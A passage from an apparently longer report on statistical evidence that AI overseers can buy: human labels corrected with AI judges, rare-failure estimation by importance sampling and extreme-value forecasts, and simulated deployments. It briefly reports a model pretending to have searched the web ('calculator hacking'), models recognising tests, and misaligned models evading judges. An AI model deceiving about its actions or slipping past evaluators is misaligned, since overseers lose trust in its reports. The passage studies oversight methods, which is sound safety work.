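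Forecasts of large runs would be more convincing if developers published them before training and reported every result, including the misses. The record would have to include changes of method like the one in early 2026, because a forecaster that works only while the method stays the same will fail when the overseer most needs it.

Bounds should face a similar test. Whenever overseers approve an agent because of a bound, they could write down each of the bound's premises, how they checked it, and what they would expect to see if it were false. After a few years, they could count how often premises had failed and how long the failures had gone unnoticed. If premises failed about as often as the simulation's forecasts, and the failures took longer to notice, the proofs would give overseers little reason to prefer bounds.

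## Costs, and using a simulation inside a valid bound

An overseer with a limited budget has to decide which evidence to buy. Prices differ a lot between companies, so suppose it costs $10 to have a person check one of the coding agent's tasks and $10,000 to fine-tune the agent once.

| Purchase | Price | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 clean tests | $300,000 | This agent does harm on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks like those in the sample (95% confidence) |
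| 3 million clean tests | $30 million | The same, for 1 in a million |
| 1,000 human labels | $10,000 | A harm rate near 5%, to within 1.35 percentage points |
| Replay of 300 of the 1,000 training segments | $3,000 | The company probably didn't alter ten or more segments |
| Replay of all 1,000 segments | $10,000 | The recorded training produced this agent |
| Ten stand-ins, none of which fails | $100,000 | The recipe produces a bad agent at most 26% of the time |
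| 299 stand-ins, none of which fails | $3 million | The recipe produces a bad agent at most 1% of the time |
| Metagradients for one question | $30,000 to $50,000 | Which training examples raised or lowered one measurement |
| A forecast from the data alone | A few AI readings of the dataset | Which datasets look riskiest (about 11% of the cases it clears still go wrong) |

The prices for stand-ins exclude the audits, and the limits of 26% and 1% assume those audits catch every bad agent. The forecast looks almost free because Chen and colleagues have already paid for the fine-tuning runs used to train their forecaster.

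Most simulations cost more when training costs more, but the cost of testing depends on how rare the harm has to be. If the company had trained its agent from scratch for $100 million, ten full-size stand-ins would cost $1 billion, but checking 30,000 tasks would still cost $300,000.

Evidence that takes few resources to produce is also no use if it answers the wrong question, as a full replay does when an overseer wants to know the harm rate. Kaur makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack a model to find its failures. Its value as evidence depends on how much the results would differ between a safe model and a dangerous one. If a red team can break every model, even many successful attacks don't help the overseer tell safe models from dangerous ones.

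### Correcting a prediction with human labels

Most of the $300,000 pays for human review. An AI judge could read the results of a million tasks much more cheaply, but it would make mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to use its judgments without assuming they are correct.

Let Y be 1 if the agent did harm on a task and 0 if it didn't, and let f be the judge's verdict, also 1 or 0. On every task, Y = f + (Y − f), so the same is true of the averages: the true harm rate is the average verdict plus the average error. The overseer can estimate the average verdict from N tasks that only the judge has read, and the average error from n tasks that people have checked as well:

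estimated harm rate = average of f over N tasks + average of (Y − f) over n labelled tasks

If the judge overlooks a lot of harm, the second term is positive and raises the estimate by the right amount on average, however bad the judge is.

The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add. Writing σ² for a variance, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²(Y − f)/n + σ²(f)/N)

compared with 1.96 × √(σ²(Y)/n) for human labels alone.

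Suppose an agent fails on 5% of tasks, people label 1,000 of them, and the judge reads another 1,000,000. The variance of Y is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, so the labels alone give a margin of 1.35 percentage points. If the judge is wrong on 1% of tasks, with as many false alarms as misses, then Y − f is 1 on 0.5% of tasks, −1 on another 0.5%, and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.01. Using the judge reduces the margin to 1.96 × √(0.01/1,000 + 0.0475/1,000,000), or 0.62 points. Getting the same margin without the judge would take about 4,700 labels.

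A biased judge can do just as well. If all of its mistakes were misses, the average verdict would be 4%, the correction would add back about one percentage point, and the margin would still be 0.62.

A useless judge makes the margin wider. If it decided by tossing a coin, the variance of Y − f would be about 0.30 and the margin 3.4 points. The interval would still contain the true rate about 95% of the time, but the overseer would get a narrower one by ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's predictions by a number λ, which the method chooses automatically. When the predictions are useless, λ is close to 0 and the margin returns to about 1.35 points.

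The company could also get the prediction f by running a cheap stand-in on the million tasks and using the judge's verdicts on the stand-in's work instead of the agent's. People would then check the real agent on 1,000 tasks. The margin would shrink if the stand-in behaved like the agent. If it behaved as differently as Olmo 3 did from o3, the margin would grow and the company would have wasted money on the simulation, but the overseer would not end up with false confidence in the agent.

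This works under two conditions. The labelled tasks must come from the same source as the others, so people can't label only the tasks that are easy to check. The judge must also be independent of the data, so it can't be trained on the same 1,000 labels used to correct it. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) relaxes the second condition for tests that proceed one step at a time, so an overseer can improve the judge along the way.

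### Why the correction helps little with rare harm

The coding agent's limit is 1 in 10,000, not 5%. When harm is that rare, the variance of Y is about 0.0001. A judge that is wrong on 1% of tasks has an error variance of 0.01, a hundred times larger, so using it without tuning would make the margin ten times wider. The judge reduces the margin only if its mistakes are rarer than the harm.

The interval can be unreliable even when the judge is excellent. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1 in 20,000 tasks. About 95% of the time, a sample of 1,000 labels will contain none of its mistakes. The overseer would then estimate the variance of the error as zero and report an interval that is far too narrow. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which needs a reasonable number of mistakes in the sample. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to help decide what to label, reports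 that its intervals missed the true value much too often (severe undercoverage) on one dataset of rare events.

An exact method avoids the false precision but removes the saving. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of the million tasks and clears the other 999,000. People can check every flagged task for $10,000, which is worth doing. But any harm the judge missed is among the cleared tasks, and by the 3/n rule people would have to check about 30,000 of those to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are harmful.

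### AI judges in recent evaluations

Evaluators already combine a few human labels with many from AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a large set that only an AI judge has labelled and a small calibration set that people have labelled too. Using the large set alone gives biased results, partly because AI judges avoid extreme ratings.

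Some judges are too inaccurate to help much. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, and agreed with them 68.34% of the time. If both chatbots win equally often and the judge's mistakes are unbiased, the variance of its errors is about 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the human votes. The untuned method would then give a margin about 12% wider than the votes alone, and even the best λ would make it only about 7% narrower. The paper's remedy is a classifier that predicts where GPT-5.2 and people will agree, which is used to filter the comparisons.

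If the overseer skips the correction, the judge's mistakes directly affect the bound. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses an AI judge's verdicts to compute upper bounds on how often agents choose suitable tools. It reports that 14 of 200 verdicts checked against human labels were wrong, an error rate of 7%. That rate may be acceptable for a bound on a common behaviour, but it is 700 times the coding agent's limit.

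*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies how much human review a judge can replace. Given a maximum error rate and a confidence level, it looks for the largest share of an agent's runs that the judge can decide alone. Evaluators usually run many agents, or one agent many times, on the same tasks, and runs that share a task aren't independent trials. Keeping only one run per task fixes this, but leaves so little data that the method certifies almost nothing. The paper instead resamples whole tasks and accounts for having tried several thresholds.

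### When to pay for the full test

A forecast can also help the company decide when to spend money. Suppose people must review the coding agent's work, at $3,000 a day, until the agent passes the $300,000 test, which costs as much as 100 days of review. Nobody knows when a newer model will replace the agent. If that happens within 100 days, the company should never buy the test. Otherwise, it should buy the test on the first day.

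Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem: a skier can rent skis each day or buy them once, without knowing how long the season will last. A safe rule is to pay for 99 days of review and buy the test on day 100. In the worst case, the agent is still in service on day 100, and the company pays the equivalent of 199 days of review when buying the test on the first day would have cost the equivalent of 100, a ratio of 1.99. No rule that avoids random choices can guarantee a single ratio below 2 for every price of the test.

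The company might instead follow a forecast of how long the agent will stay in service. If the forecast is 30 days, the company never buys the test. If the agent then stays for 1,000 days, the company pays ten times the minimum, and this ratio grows without limit the longer the agent stays.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) gives a rule between these two. The company picks a number λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the λ in PPI++). If the forecast is 100 days or more, it buys the test at the start of day 100λ. If the forecast is shorter, it waits until day 100/λ. The total cost is at most (1 + λ) times the minimum if the forecast is right, and at most (1 + 1/λ) times the minimum however wrong the forecast is.

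With λ = 0.5, the company buys the test on day 50 or day 200. The table gives costs in days of review.

| Forecast | What happens | Cost | Minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | Right: the agent stays 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | Wrong: it leaves after 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | Right: it leaves after 30 days | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | Wrong: it stays 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

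With λ = 0.5, the guarantees are 1.5 and 3. A company that trusted its forecast more could set λ to 0.1 and get 1.1 and 11. Setting λ to 1 gives the safe rule again. According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), Wei and Zhang proved in 2020 that no rule without random choices can improve one guarantee without making the other worse. Kumar and colleagues show that choosing the day at random, with suitable probabilities, lowers the expected ratios for λ = 0.5 to about 1.27 and 2.61. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for forecasts that give a probability for each possible length of season.

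In this example, a bad forecast costs money but doesn't make the agent more dangerous, because either the reviewers or the test always cover the agent's work. If the company used a forecast of harm to decide whether to test at all, the theorem would not bound the damage from a bad forecast.

### Making rare failures common

The overseer can use a simulation to produce very rare failures more often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls ordinary sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. Importance sampling, an older statistical method, draws samples from a different source where the event is common and then reweights them.

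*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often. It weights each output by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose that on some task the coding agent deletes data once in 10,000 runs, and the copy makes every way of deleting data 1,000 times as likely. In 500 runs, the copy deletes data about 50 times. Each deletion has a weight of 1/1,000, so the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 runs gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Five hundred runs of the real agent would probably have shown no deletions.

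In experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The altered model is a kind of model organism, but the overseer doesn't have to assume that it fails as often as the real one, because the method weights the samples to correct for the difference.

The weights can't help with a failure that the copy hardly ever produces. Suppose the agent can delete data in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The copy raises the first to 1 in 10 but lowers the second to 1 in a million. In 500 runs the overseer will almost certainly see only the first kind and report about half the true rate. In the rare case that a deletion of the second kind appears, it has a weight of 50 and makes the estimate far too high. The average over many repetitions would be exactly right, but that doesn't help an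 overseer who has only one estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by penalising copies that concentrate on a few ways of failing. Their most easily verified tests used two small models and events as rare as 1 in a billion, whose probabilities they could check independently. In those tests, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute for making the copy. They also warn that an overseer can't use the observed weights to certify that the copy covers failures nobody has seen. The estimate is unbiased, but an overseer can't treat it as an upper limit, as they can with 3/n.

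In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without building a copy. They repeatedly move the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the failure.

Altering or steering a model requires access to its internals, so an outside auditor would need the company's cooperation. Someone also still has to recognise each failure. Angell and colleagues use an AI judge for this, but acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm that the judge would miss.

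### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and others, presents a method for forecasting rare failures from a small test, even if no failures occurred in it. The method measures the probability that the model would produce the bad behaviour on each test input, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities.

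Let Q(n) be the probability level that one input in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the company tests 1,000 tasks, and −ln Q is 12 for the worst task in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. These correspond to probabilities of about 6 in a million and 3 in 10,000. The factor is 8/12, or two thirds, so the forecast for the worst task in a million is 8 × (2/3)³, or about 2.4, which is a probability of about 9%. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which makes the relationship a straight line, and fit that line to the ten highest scores.

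The straight line is an assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions, and one of them, the Gumbel, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with the formulas that predict a model's loss as a reason to expect the Gumbel, and they present this analogy as intuition.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous information, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time. They didn't test extrapolations of more than three orders of magnitude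 or give a margin of error for their forecasts.

The method takes little work only if the probabilities are easy to measure. When the failure is one specific piece of text, a single pass through the model gives its probability. A coding agent can do harm in many ways, so the company would have to estimate the probability by running each task repeatedly. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, more than three times as many as the clean test. An AI judge could check these runs, and importance sampling could reduce their number.

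*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The line must stay straight all the way to the size of the deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one coding task in 20,000 involves an obscure database on which the agent always fails, a test of 1,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of including one. If the test includes none, the ten highest scores will all come from other kinds of task and contain no warning about the database.

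The test of the forecast used toxic messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT. A reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested.

One proposal is to change the model instead of the forecaster, by fine-tuning it until its worst failures follow the forecast line. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14 in a simple game and about 60 in a task where a model has to keep a password secret. Without safeguards, the fine-tuning can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one such run, the forecast improved while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a risk score.

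### Rehearsing a deployment

All of these methods need inputs that resemble real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, get them from an older model's conversations. They remove the older model's last reply from each conversation, have the new model write a replacement, and count how often the replacements show misbehavior. This simulates the new model's use, not its training. The OpenAI study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

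For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across three releases, most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and overall the method did no better than assuming every rate would stay the same.

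The rehearsal also made the model less likely to recognize that it was being tested. An AI detector classified at least 98.9% of runs in traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. This supports the premise that the model behaves the same way in the test as in deployment.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Human labels on the simulated replies would not have corrected an error like this, because the model misbehaved less often in the simulation than in real use. Correcting it requires labels from real use, which the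 company can collect only after release, perhaps during a small trial.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their tools change files and contact other systems. Williams and colleagues gave a second AI model access to a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, and had it imitate the tools. Another model then did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

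Rare failures remain a problem at this scale. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting for the choice, as in importance sampling. They add that even this would fail if the new model had abilities or tools that were never used in the old conversations.
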